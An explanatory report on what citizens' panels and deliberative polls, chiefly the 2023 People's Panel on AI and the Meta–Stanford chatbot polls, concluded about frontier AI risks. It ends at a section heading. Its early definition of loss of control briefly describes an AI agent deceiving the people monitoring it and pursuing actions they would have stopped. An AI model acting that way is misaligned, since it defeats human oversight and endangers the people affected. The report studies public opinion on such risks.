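# What citizens' panels and deliberative polls concluded about frontier AI risks

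## What lay deliberation is and what counts as a frontier AI risk

Lay deliberation is a way of finding out what members of the public think about a policy question after they have learned about it and discussed it. Organisers usually choose people by lottery, give them briefings and access to experts, and publish the participants' conclusions. In the OECD chapter *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė traces the practice to the 1970s, when Ned Crosby designed the citizens' jury in the United States and Peter Dienel developed a similar process in Germany. Public authorities have since used such methods for questions about hospital sites, city budgets, nuclear reactors and abortion law.

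Since 2023, civil society groups, universities and AI companies have applied the same methods to artificial intelligence. Over the same period, governments and AI developers have warned that the most capable systems could cause harm on a very large scale. The exercises can help show whether ordinary people share that worry after studying the subject. How well they can show this depends on which risks count as frontier risks and on what the organisers left participants free to say.

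### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from drafting a letter to writing software. The definition of frontier AI here is close to the one in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the first international summit on the subject. At the time, frontier models included those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which are the examples in *Frontier AI* (2023), a UK government discussion paper for the same summit.

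The set of frontier models changes whenever a developer releases something better. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the term for that reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling it "an undefinable moving-target term" that leaves existing models outside regulation. This is a problem for anyone drafting a law, and California's legislators dealt with it by setting a computation threshold. The act they passed in September 2025 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The loose definition is good enough for reading what citizens said in a particular year, as long as the reader remembers that a panel in 2023 and a panel in 2026 were considering different models.

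Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon built with AI help or the loss of human control over AI systems. The California act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things in that incident: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Members of the public do not use statutory thresholds, so the kind of harm they describe is a better guide to their conclusions than the number of casualties.

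The standard example of misuse is a person with little training in biology who uses a model to work out how to make and release a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at the 2023 summit, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. They did so because their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, although the tests did not show that the models would.

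Loss of control is harder to picture. One example is an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as giving answers) that deceives the people monitoring it and continues with something they would have stopped. It can also happen more slowly. The UK government's *Frontier AI* has one heading for systems that actively reduce human control and another for humans increasingly handing control to misaligned systems, whose aims differ from what people intended. The slower version matters when interpreting what lay people say, because a participant who never mentions robots but fears that everyone will depend on these systems until nobody can switch them off is still describing loss of control.

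### What governments named at Bletchley

The British government held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed a joint text there, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier, and that these could come from intentional misuse or from unintended problems of control when a system's behaviour departs from human intent. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying risks such as disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of these models.

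The signatories first addressed nearer harms. They noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and posed significant risks there. Their list of matters to address includes human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias, privacy and data protection. They added the danger of manipulated or deceptive content and called all of these issues "critically important". The joint agenda near the end of the text is narrower, committing the signatories to build shared evidence about frontier risks and to make national policies in light of those risks. *After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023), a University of Southampton position paper from the following month, concluded that the governments had recognised the everyday harms but left them out of their resolutions.

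British officials had planned it that way. The UK government's introduction to the summit focused on two risks, misuse and loss of control, and argued that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to addressing misinformation, bias and mass automation. Critics in industry, academia and civil society found this too narrow because people were already suffering from the harms it set aside. Hawes and Hall had some sympathy with the critics but doubted that cooperation on long-term risk had held back cooperation on anything else.

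The discussion at the summit went beyond the planned topics. According to the roundtable chairs' summaries (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023), the group on misuse thought that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks, including the design of biological weapons, slightly easier for less sophisticated people. The group on loss of control judged that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk, and that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models. A further group, on AI in society, described "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The last two groups therefore used "existential" for quite different worries. A citizen who fears for democracy or fair treatment has a serious concern, and may well be right to put it first, but it differs from concern about mass casualties or lost control, and counting the two together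 would hide the comparison that matters here.

The public had little part in the summit. The organisers limited it to about 100 participants and offered everyone else question-and-answer sessions on social media. But the group on AI in society concluded that governments should seek out a wide cross-section of citizens, and a separate citizens' panel met alongside the summit to reach its own verdict.

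### Three ways of asking the public

An ordinary opinion survey questions people without first informing them about the topic. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* makes the common criticism that the answers are surface impressions of "sound bites and headlines", because a person whose single opinion changes nothing has little reason to study the issue. Political scientists call this rational ignorance, and it seems to describe how most people would approach a question about AI and pathogens.

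A mini-public is a small group of lay people, chosen to resemble the wider population, who learn about an issue and deliberate on it. Citizens' juries, panels and assemblies are all mini-publics. Organisers select members by sortition, a lottery with some balancing. They commonly post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations at random and then, from those who accept, draw a group that matches the population on traits such as age and sex. Members hear from experts, and can often ask for more speakers if they think something is missing. They then write recommendations. In an assembly, members also hear from affected groups and vote on the recommendations. Compared with a survey, this process adds people's reasons for their views and proposals that no pollster had thought of.

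A deliberative poll surveys people before and after a weekend of learning and discussion. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988. The organisers poll a random sample and send its members balanced briefings. They then bring the members together in small moderated groups, let the groups question competing experts, and ask the original survey questions again. Strictly speaking, the participants are a mini-public too, but they produce survey answers instead of a joint text. The second survey can show how firmly a majority held its initial view. In a London poll in January 2010, support for full disclosure of politicians' and civil servants' contacts with lobbyists fell from 89% of participants before deliberation to 59% afterwards.

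The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab holds that such shifts represent the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged. That claim depends on how representative the sample is and how balanced the briefings are. A before-and-after comparison alone also cannot separate the effect of deliberation from the effects of news between the surveys or of answering the same questionnaire twice. A control group that answers both surveys without deliberating addresses much of this problem.

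A public-input pilot is a trial in which an AI developer, or a partner, collects lay views meant to inform the developer's decisions. The term refers to who wants the views and why, so a pilot can use any method, including a deliberative poll. In October 2023, Meta ran a forum on chatbots with Stanford. Democracy Technologies, an outlet that observed the forum, reported that no private company had initiated a deliberative poll about its own products before Meta did. A pilot can add to a survey by taking lay views directly to the people who can change the product, but the company decides how much influence those views have. A Meta manager told the outlet that the firm's commitment was "very real", but Meta had not agreed to any specific follow-up in advance.

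The table compares the methods. The averages are from Česnulaitytė and are based on 289 cases. The pilot column uses Meta's forum as its example.

| | Mini-public | Deliberative poll | Public-input pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Lottery, balanced to match the population | Random, representative sample | Up to the developer or its partner |
| Average size | 34 for a jury or panel, 90 for an assembly | 226 | No standard size |
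| Average meeting time | 4.1 days for a jury or panel, 18.8 for an assembly | 1.6 days | No standard; Meta held two sessions of about three hours |
| Information | Experts and stakeholders, often more on request | Balanced briefings, competing experts | Varies; Meta supplied a 50-page pack and six experts |
| Output | Recommendations in the group's own words | Survey answers before and after | Lay views for the developer to weigh |

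If 34 people were a simple random sample, a percentage from them would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way at the usual 95% level; for 226 people, it would be about 6.5. A panel's vote of 20 to 14 is therefore very weak evidence of how the country would divide, and the panel's value lies in its arguments. The averages cover only processes that public authorities commissioned and that met face to face for at least a day. Exercises backed by a company or university, or held online, can differ considerably.

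### Prompted, volunteered or absent

Deliberative formats differ in how much say participants have over what they discuss. With a closed agenda, participants judge proposals the organisers wrote, while an open agenda lets them add their own concerns to the result. Deliberative polls almost have to use a closed agenda, since before-and-after answers are comparable only if the questions stay the same, and Česnulaitytė notes that the design leaves participants no room to influence the process. By contrast, the Dutch G1000 opens with a day on which 150 to 1,000 citizens meet with no agenda at all.

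A deliberation can be lively even when its agenda is restricted. A small group in a deliberative poll may ask an expert about biological weapons, but the results will not reflect that concern if the questionnaire has no item on them. Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that public bodies limit deliberation before they select any experts or participants. In Meta's case, the company's teams chose the topics with Stanford.

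A concern about catastrophic risk can therefore appear in the results, or be absent from them, in four ways. A hypothetical panel of forty people in a mid-sized town can serve as an example.

A panel's concern about a risk is prompted if the panel heard about that risk during the sessions. For example, a biologist might explain on the first morning how a model could help someone make a pathogen, and on the last day the panel might rank biological weapons second among its concerns. That ranking is evidence of how people weigh the danger once they have heard about it, though the biologist's persuasiveness may have raised it. Ranking the danger ninth out of ten, or dismissing it as far-fetched, would also be evidence.

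A risk is **volunteered** when participants raise it without the organisers suggesting it. For example, the speakers talk only about hospitals and schools, but a bus driver asks what happens if AI systems stop taking orders. Her table discusses this, and the final recommendations include a demand for an off switch. The idea may have come from a film, but a participant already had it in mind, and the group chose to spend part of its report on it.

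**Absent under an open agenda.** The speakers are the same, and at the end the organisers hand out a blank sheet headed "What else should the government worry about?" The panel lists job losses, scams and homework, but no catastrophe. This is weaker evidence than a low ranking, because some panellists may never have come across the idea of an AI catastrophe, but it gives some indication of what was foremost in their minds.

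When a closed agenda leaves out a risk, its absence from the results cannot show that participants rejected it or ranked it low, because nobody asked them about it. Suppose organisers ask forty people to vote yes or no on twelve proposals for a chatbot in the council's housing office, none of which concerns weapons or loss of control. Neither risk would appear in the results, whether thirty of the participants were seriously worried about both or nobody had ever thought about them.

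## The People's Panel on AI, November 2023

The People's Panel on AI was a mini-public that met in the week of the Bletchley summit. Eleven people from across England spent four days in London at the AI Fringe, a series of public events that ran alongside the summit, and watched a recording of part of the summit. On Friday 3 November 2023 they presented seven recommendations. They also wrote a short review of what the Fringe and the summit had covered well and what they neglected.

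The agenda was open for both lists. Catastrophic risk appears in the review but not in the seven recommendations, so someone who reads only the recommendations will misunderstand the panel's views.

### Organisers, funders and members

Connected by Data, a British organisation that argues for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, ran the panel. According to the project's web page, *People's Panel on AI*, the idea came from a podcast about citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a group of voters studies a ballot measure on behalf of the rest. The organisers wanted citizens to review the summit and the Fringe in a similar way. They reasoned that AI would affect everyone, so industry, government and elite institutions should not shape the debate alone. They put the project together in six weeks.

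The Mozilla Foundation was the panel's anchor funder. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public also supported it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had objected to the term "frontier AI". Hopkins Van Mil, a facilitation firm, ran the discussions.

These organisations already favoured public involvement in AI, one of the matters before the panel. Mozilla backed the project because it believed the public should influence the direction of AI. Tim Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director, criticised the government's preparations for the summit. He wrote in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that official engagement beforehand had included few, if any, direct discussions with the public, although the government worried that public scepticism and fear were slowing the adoption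 of AI (Davies, 2023). When the panel later asked for more public involvement, it was agreeing with its hosts. The request may have been entirely sincere, but it is weaker evidence of what lay people would say unaided than a conclusion in which the hosts had no stake.

To recruit the panel, the Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for citizens' panels, sent information to 4,123 people on an opt-in list, and about 490 (12%) were interested. The foundation then drew 12 of them by a balanced (stratified) lottery, and 11 took part. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, described the twelve as evenly split by gender, aged 22 to 70, from rural and urban areas, and broadly similar to the UK population in ethnic diversity. The draw also took account of experience with AI, so the group ranged from complete beginners to people who felt confident explaining how it works.

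This is a looser method than posting invitations to random addresses. Everyone on the list had already agreed to hear about events of this kind, and seven in eight did not take up this one. The panel's independent evaluator raised caveats about the members' education and prior knowledge of AI. Both could affect how easily someone follows a week of policy discussion, and perhaps also which dangers seem familiar. The draw at least partly accounted for prior knowledge, but Davies did not list education among the traits it balanced. A lottery for twelve places cannot balance many traits anyway, and eleven people are far too few to show how opinion divides in the country.

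The members first met on Zoom on Wednesday 25 October, for two hours of introductions and background. Some had used AI at work, planned a holiday with ChatGPT or talked to a smart speaker, while others had never knowingly used an AI tool. When the organisers asked members for one word to sum up how they felt, the answers included "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential".

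### What the panel heard in London

The London sessions began on Tuesday 31 October with AI applications the members already knew, such as social media, facial recognition and food delivery. The members went on to the British Library to hear Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, and Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*. Sir Nigel Shadbolt and the MP Chloe Smith then discussed why the current conversation about AI safety was needed. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation joined the members for an hour of reflection at the end of the day.

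Davies thought these familiar products were a good starting point for regulating frontier AI. Members had asked, for instance, whether the default settings for smart-speaker recordings should change and what social media algorithms should optimize for. He argued that the values behind such questions could guide rules for newer systems. That seems right for privacy or transparency, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, because people have no everyday experience of that problem to reason from.

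On Wednesday the members tried generative AI tools. They asked ChatGPT who the prime minister was and got the answer Boris Johnson, as of January 2022. Many were surprised that such models rely on data gathered only up to a particular date. They also visited a "Hopes and Fears" lab, where they talked one to one with scientists applying AI in health, education and work, and with researchers studying truth and fairness. One member concluded that medical AI could not outperform an existing doctor where there was no data to learn from.

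Learning about AI's limits mostly reassured the panel. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, quoted a facilitator's summary: "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." But these were the limits of a chatbot in November 2023, and the governments at Bletchley were mainly worried about what later models might do. Someone who learns that ChatGPT does not know the prime minister's name can rightly fear it less, but has learned nothing about the models of 2026.

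During questions at Wednesday's Fringe session on public voice and AI, panel members asked whether the whole debate should have started with the good of society rather than the technology. That evening they tried this approach by asking where people want to live, how they want to work and travel, and how to deal with climate change. They had found the Fringe's examples of AI for climate action very limited. After sessions on the creative industries, they doubted whether quicker scripts and films were worth the loss of jobs and of room for creativity.

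Thursday's sessions focused on institutions. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), the members attended a Fringe session on the future of work and then watched a recording from the summit. In the afternoon they had their own session on what government, industry and others should each do in governing AI, with four expert witnesses: Katie Arthur from the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Martin Tisné of Luminate Strategic Initiatives, Jack Stilgoe of Responsible AI UK, and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. The day ended with a Fringe discussion of democratic institutions and processes. Its speakers included Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who had relayed calls at the summit for AI advisory bodies to include randomly selected citizens.

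None of these sessions was about catastrophic risk, and Connected by Data's daily accounts do not show any speaker arguing in person that this risk was serious. The most likely exception is the first day's discussion of AI safety. Clegg was probably sceptical of it. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reported that week that he had called public fears about AI's capabilities a "moral panic", like earlier fears about video games and bicycles, although it is not clear that he used the phrase in front of the panel. The Fringe had a session on "AI safety cultures" on the Thursday, advertised in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) between sessions on law and on democracy, but Connected by Data did not include it among the sessions the panel attended.

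The panel's strongest source on catastrophic risk that week was therefore the summit recording. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* lists the first three roundtables, which covered misuse (including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity), unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* confirms that the chairs reported back in a livestream at the end of the first day. The panel watched those reports the next day. If the chairs kept close to the UK government's published summaries, the members heard about AI-assisted weapons and a possible existential danger from later models. They would have heard this in a few minutes of video, with no specialist in the room to question.

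Some panel members found the sessions very positive about AI, which is a reason to be careful with any finding that their fears declined. The panel also had a printed readout from the summit but no time to review it in detail as a group, so its verdict on Bletchley was a considered reaction to the main points rather than a judgement on the text.

### First worries, red lines and a hopeful future

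On the Zoom call, before members heard any of the London speakers, the organisers asked which AI issues they were already thinking about. The answers are the closest the exercise came to volunteered concerns. Members talked about healthcare, mostly as a benefit. They asked how algorithms shape what people see on social media, whether AI makes information easier to manipulate and how it would affect employment. On safety, they asked, "Can it get into the wrong hands?" The panel's initial concerns also included AI getting "out of hand".

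The phrases "wrong hands" and "out of hand" match the two main dangers on the summit's agenda. The first describes misuse, and the second may describe a problem of control. Neither shows how bad the members thought things could get, since "wrong hands" could also mean a fraudster with a voice-cloning tool. Still, members had raised both ideas in some form before hearing a speaker in London, which counts against the view that only specialists have such worries.

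Members also asked what happens when people come to rely on AI every day. They may have been worried that this reliance could grow into the slower kind of loss of control, but they could equally have been worried about losing skills or about a system failing on a busy day. It is unclear from Davies's account of the call which they meant.

By the end of the week the panel had also discussed red lines, meaning things AI should never do. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, summarised them from the facilitators' fuller report:

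- AI should not increase inequality or division in society.
- Nobody should use it for profiling that undermines equality.
- Nobody should abuse personal data.
- AI should not replace human interaction where that is the best option for society, or take over critical roles such as those of judges and jurors.

These red lines limit how institutions treat people. The last one demands human control, but in courtrooms and services, and it would apply to an ordinary system as much as to a frontier model. No red line in this summary forbids help with weapons or requires that people be able to shut a system down. The members may have thought such rules too obvious to state, or they may have been thinking of the harms they had spent most of the week discussing. The values they wanted behind AI had a similar focus, including kindness, empathy, the right to work and attention to present problems such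 as the struggles of younger people.

On Thursday the members wrote a "postcard from the future" describing the world of 2028 if AI was going well. They imagined cancer research and automated prescriptions, higher crop yields and less hunger, affordable housing, less screen time, and more autonomy for people with limited mobility. They wanted legislation against harmful online content with "serious consequences if broken". One postcard described a future that was "not frightening" because people had learned about AI. Because members were asked to describe success, the postcards are evidence only of their hopes, and the exercise could not have brought out catastrophic risk.

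### The seven recommendations

The panel had Friday morning to pull the week together before its presentation at half past one. Its recommendations, as Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, recorded them, were:

1. A global governing body for AI, with citizens, impartial experts and governments from across the world, including the global south.
2. A system of AI governance in the UK with citizens at the heart of decisions. Roundtables of scientists, ethicists, companies and others would supply evidence, and government and citizens would work with them on decisions.
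3. Awareness raising about AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering opportunities as well as risks such as addiction to social media.
4. A safe transition into working alongside AI, with training so that nobody is left behind. Employers could pay into a fund for retraining.
5. A continued national conversation about AI, in which the People's Panel itself would carry on. The members pointed out that citizens already make life-changing decisions on juries.
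6. Inclusive collaboration to set out a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
7. Transparency from everyone involved at all times. One example was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would protect intellectual property but allow open sharing when something went wrong.

Much of this list is about who makes decisions. The panel gave citizens a formal place in its first, second and fifth recommendations, and in the sixth it asked for inclusive collaboration without saying who would organise it. It was less specific about what a regulator should prohibit or require. Members had been tougher in discussion, where they looked to the European Union's plans, asked why the UK was not developing stronger binding law, and wanted penalties for breaking it. None of the seven recommendations mentions penalties or anything similar. "How are you going to regulate if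 you don't have repercussions?" asked one member, quoted in the AI Fringe partners' joint publication, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*.

Two of the panel's proposals could help with catastrophic risk, although the panel did not present them that way. It gave participation and regulatory collaboration as its reasons for a global governing body, but such a body could also deal with a danger that no single country can contain, which is one reason people who fear such dangers often want one. The flight recorder comes from aviation, an industry that takes rare disasters very seriously. Connected by Data later described it as a tamper-proof record that investigators could open when the public interest required it. A flight recorder works by making later flights safer, so it is a good answer to errors that a society can survive and learn from, but a much poorer one to a first accident that kills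 on a very large scale.

The table follows the main concerns from the point where members raised them to the final list.

| Concern | Where it came up | In the seven recommendations? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Online session; Thursday; review of the week | Yes, the fourth |
| A public say in decisions | Wednesday; review of the week | Yes, the first, second and fifth |
| Harm from social media | Online session; review of the week | As one example, in the third |
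| The power of technologists | Review of the week | Only indirectly, through a role for citizens |
| Binding law with penalties | Discussion during the week | Governance, but no penalties |
| Manipulated information and elections | Online session; review of the week | No |
| Personal data and unfair datasets | Tuesday; red lines | No |
| Climate change | Wednesday; review of the week | No |
| AI in the wrong hands or "out of hand" | Initial concerns | No |
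| AI as a weapon of mass destruction | Review of the week | No |

One member was surprised at how few of the concerns had made it into the recommendations. The table shows that few did, and that catastrophic risk was not the only one left out. The recommendations also omitted climate change, which members had raised more than once, and personal data, which had been a common thread of the first day. The panel had probably not stopped caring about privacy by Friday, since the abuse of personal data was one of its red lines. The omissions in the last two rows are likewise weak evidence that members had stopped caring about those concerns.

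Davies did not explain why some concerns survived and others did not, but the limited time must have been part of the reason. A group with one morning to write a joint text will tend to choose proposals that most members can support and feel able to describe. Eleven lay people can say with some confidence that workers should have training, but it is harder for them to specify a safeguard against an AI-assisted pathogen, which none of the four expert witnesses had come to talk about.

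### The review of the summit and the Fringe

On the same Friday morning, the panel considered how well the two events had represented the public's concerns. It made one list of things it was glad to have heard and another of things it had wanted to hear more about.

The members were glad that the speakers paid attention to creative work, education, jobs and elections, and emphasised regulation and governance. They welcomed the discussion of the politics of AI, including the fact that not everyone thinks the technology is a good idea. They were also glad that the Bletchley Declaration recognised the importance of AI safety, and approved of the comparisons with safety in nuclear power and aviation.

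The second list had five entries. The panel wanted a meaningful focus on AI and climate, more about the power technologists hold, and more about current harms, particularly through social media. It also wanted to know how citizens should be involved at all levels and to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction".

This is the panel's clearest statement about catastrophic risk, but it is easy to miss because it is one line in a list that Davies placed below the recommendations. The word "practical" matters because the members were complaining that they had heard too little about what anyone was going to do. They did not object that the summit was wasting its time on science fiction. They had welcomed comparisons with nuclear power and airlines, where safety depends on inspections and engineering, and they probably wanted to know what the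 equivalent would be for AI.

"AI as a possible weapon" could mean an AI system used directly to attack, or one that helps somebody build a biological or chemical weapon. The members may not have separated the two. Both are forms of misuse, so the phrase is not evidence of concern about systems that escape human control, though one of the initial concerns included at least a hint of that.

In the terms of the previous section, this was most likely a prompted concern. The members were reviewing a summit mainly about this kind of danger, and the day before they had watched a recording of the roundtable chairs' reports. But the idea of AI in the wrong hands had already come up on the Zoom call a week earlier, before they saw the recording. The panel could also have left the subject out of its review, as it did many others. There is less reason to suspect that the members were echoing their hosts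 here than on public participation, which the hosts were promoting.

It is unknown how many members felt strongly about the line on mass destruction. The list is unranked and records no votes, and the organisers later acknowledged that the members did not agree on every point. One persuasive person may have proposed the line and the rest may have had no objection. The list therefore doesn't show that mass destruction was the panel's top priority, and there is even less reason to say that the panel dismissed it.

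In the review, the panel wanted the summit's agenda widened to include climate and social media, and it also wanted more on catastrophic misuse, which was already central to the summit. An audience member who responded to the panel contrasted its interests with the summit's "narrow focus" on safety. That contrast fits the seven recommendations, which are about participation, education and work, and it matches what many critics of the summit were already saying, but it leaves out the panel's request for more on misuse. A government that dropped catastrophic misuse from its next summit to make room for everyday harms would have met only part of the panel's request.

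The organisers' own later account made the same simplification. Connected by Data edited a chapter on the panel for *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* and grouped the challenges the panel had identified under trust, education, social media, work and meaningful regulation. The chapter reprints all seven recommendations and the postcards from 2028, but not the request about weapons of mass destruction. It also proposes that governments test their policy by asking whether AI delivers public good against clear public priorities, instead of asking "Did we prevent the worst harms?" The question about public good fairly summarises much of what the members said, but nothing in their review suggests that they wanted it to replace the question about the worst harms.

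Another chapter of the same publication, by contributors from industry, makes a broader claim. They granted that existential risks were important but placed them outside the general public's "sphere of influence", and said that people form their opinions from the more mundane ways AI affects their daily lives. The People's Panel partly supports that claim, since most of what its members discussed was close to daily life. But it also provides a counterexample, because the members, given four days and a recording of the summit, asked for action on mass destruction.

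### What became of the panel

People from Google, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, responded warmly to the recommendations at the presentation. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told the members that their crucial point was the need to involve people in these discussions. Two members, Sharif and Janet, spoke in the opening session of techUK's Digital Ethics Summit on 6 December. Most members agreed to stay involved, and Connected by Data planned a series of Zoom meetings for them.

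In March 2024, Connected by Data held a seminar where panel members and advisers discussed the experience. The slides are in *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (Connected by Data, 2024). Davies and three members also took part in a session that year with more than 40 people from 11 companies in finance, healthcare and utilities. Both events gave members a chance to be heard, but neither obliged anyone to act.

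It is hard to attribute any effect on government policy to the panel. When the government responded to the consultation on its AI white paper in early 2024, the foreword to *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* welcomed the response's coverage of some issues raised at the Fringe, including bias, data protection, skills and training. Training was the panel's fourth recommendation, but academics and others at the Fringe had also called for it, so its appearance in the response is weak evidence that any official had listened to the panel.

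The panel's influence is easier to see in arguments about how to involve the public. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies use the panel to argue for involving everyone in decisions about AI in workplaces and communities. Jeni Tennison founded Connected by Data, which organised the panel, so the organisers were making their own argument. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity, published the essay. The foundation's *AI and the power of narratives* presents the panel as an alternative to consultations that reach many people but ask little of them. Connected by Data's policy report argues for public involvement in future summits, where mini-publics could observe the debates, question the participants and publish a review.

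At least one member kept thinking about safety after the panel ended. In *We can't shut the door once the horse has bolted*, a guest post from May 2024, June (2024) wrote that she had gone to London wary and slightly frightened and had come away optimistic, especially about medicine. But six months later she was "gravely concerned" that greed and power would take precedence over the good of humanity. AI seemed to be moving faster than she had first thought, and she asked whether the experts could keep up and whether there were sufficient safety policies to "pull the plug" if things got out of hand. This is one person's view, and she did not say what she imagined going wrong. However, she raised the matter herself in a post about her own experience, and her question about pulling the plug is close to what specialists mean by loss of control.

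The members' fifth recommendation asked for the panel to continue. In January 2026, Connected by Data still said on the project page that it was "exploring options to sustain and extend" the work. The page links to talks, reports and a seminar, but does not mention any government or company adopting any of the seven recommendations.

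## The Stanford deliberative polls on chatbots and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

On 28 and 29 October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online deliberative poll in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Meta and the lab held another in October 2024, on AI agents. In November 2025 Stanford ran a poll on agents with Meta and five other companies, and Meta and Stanford held a separate one on smart glasses.

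These polls were far larger than the People's Panel and had control groups, so they are better evidence of how opinion divides and whether deliberation changes it. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the organisers asked about products, such as what a chatbot should remember, whether it should seem human, and when an agent should check with its user. The 2023 report contains no item on weapons, loss of control or extinction. The published findings of the later polls include none either, although they show how much people would let an agent do without asking first.

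### Who set up the 2023 poll

Meta picked the four countries, all of which have many Meta users, and chose the topic with Stanford. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe an agenda of 38 proposals about how chatbots engage with users but do not say who wrote them. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, also helped run the project.

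Participants received the proposals with background material and arguments on both sides, then discussed them by video in 166 groups of about ten, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Stanford's software moderated the calls by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not spoken, and helping each group choose questions for panels of experts with competing views.

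The polling firm YouGov recruited participants from its opt-in panels. It interviewed about 16,000 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in the event. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. In the end, 1,545 people deliberated, and 1,108 controls answered the second survey without deliberating or receiving the briefings.

YouGov weighted both groups to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the results generalise to the four populations. That conclusion seems a bit strong, because weighting can correct for having too many graduates but not for having too many people who want to spend part of a weekend discussing chatbots. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, which looks high for October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

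The comparison between participants and controls is more reliable, since everyone in both groups had expressed interest. But only 39% of the people invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of the controls completed their much easier task, so the participants were probably more interested than the controls.

### Difference in differences

The change among the controls gives an estimate of what would have happened without deliberation. Subtracting it from the participants' change leaves the part that deliberation can explain. Statisticians call the result a difference in differences:

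effect of deliberation = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

In Brazil, participants became less supportive of the proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), their average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the control group's rose from 5.75 to 5.85. Chang and colleagues report a difference in differences of −1.148, based on unrounded averages. Because the control group's average hardly changed, deliberation seems to account for the whole fall.

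The same proposal looks different elsewhere.

| Country | Change among participants | Change among controls | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, the participants' changes alone overstate the effect of deliberation. They were almost as large as in Brazil, but the German control group, which did not deliberate, moved about half as far in the same direction, and the difference between the two German groups is not statistically significant.

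The method assumes that, without the event, participants would have changed by the same amount as controls. In Brazil, participants began 0.67 points lower than controls on this proposal, but a fixed gap like this does not affect the result because the method compares only how much each group changed. The result would be biased if one group tended to react more strongly to the news.

Of the report's 144 comparisons of this kind (36 ratings in each of the four countries), 30 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation very probably had some effect. The effect was usually small. The largest, the Brazilian result above, is a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Stanford points out that unchanged opinions are results too, because participants kept them after hearing the counter-arguments.

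The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. These shares combine answers about everyday life, work and personal life, according to a later report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). Chang and colleagues do not give the corresponding figures for the controls, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from deliberating. Some of it may have come from trying chatbots, since the share of American participants who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3% over the same period.

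It is also doubtful that the participants were well informed by the end, though they mostly knew more than before. The share of Germans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to make things up) rose from 39.5% to 60.0%, the largest gain in knowledge in any country. But fewer than half in every country could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work after the event, and in Brazil the share fell slightly, to 36.5%.

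### What participants wanted from chatbots

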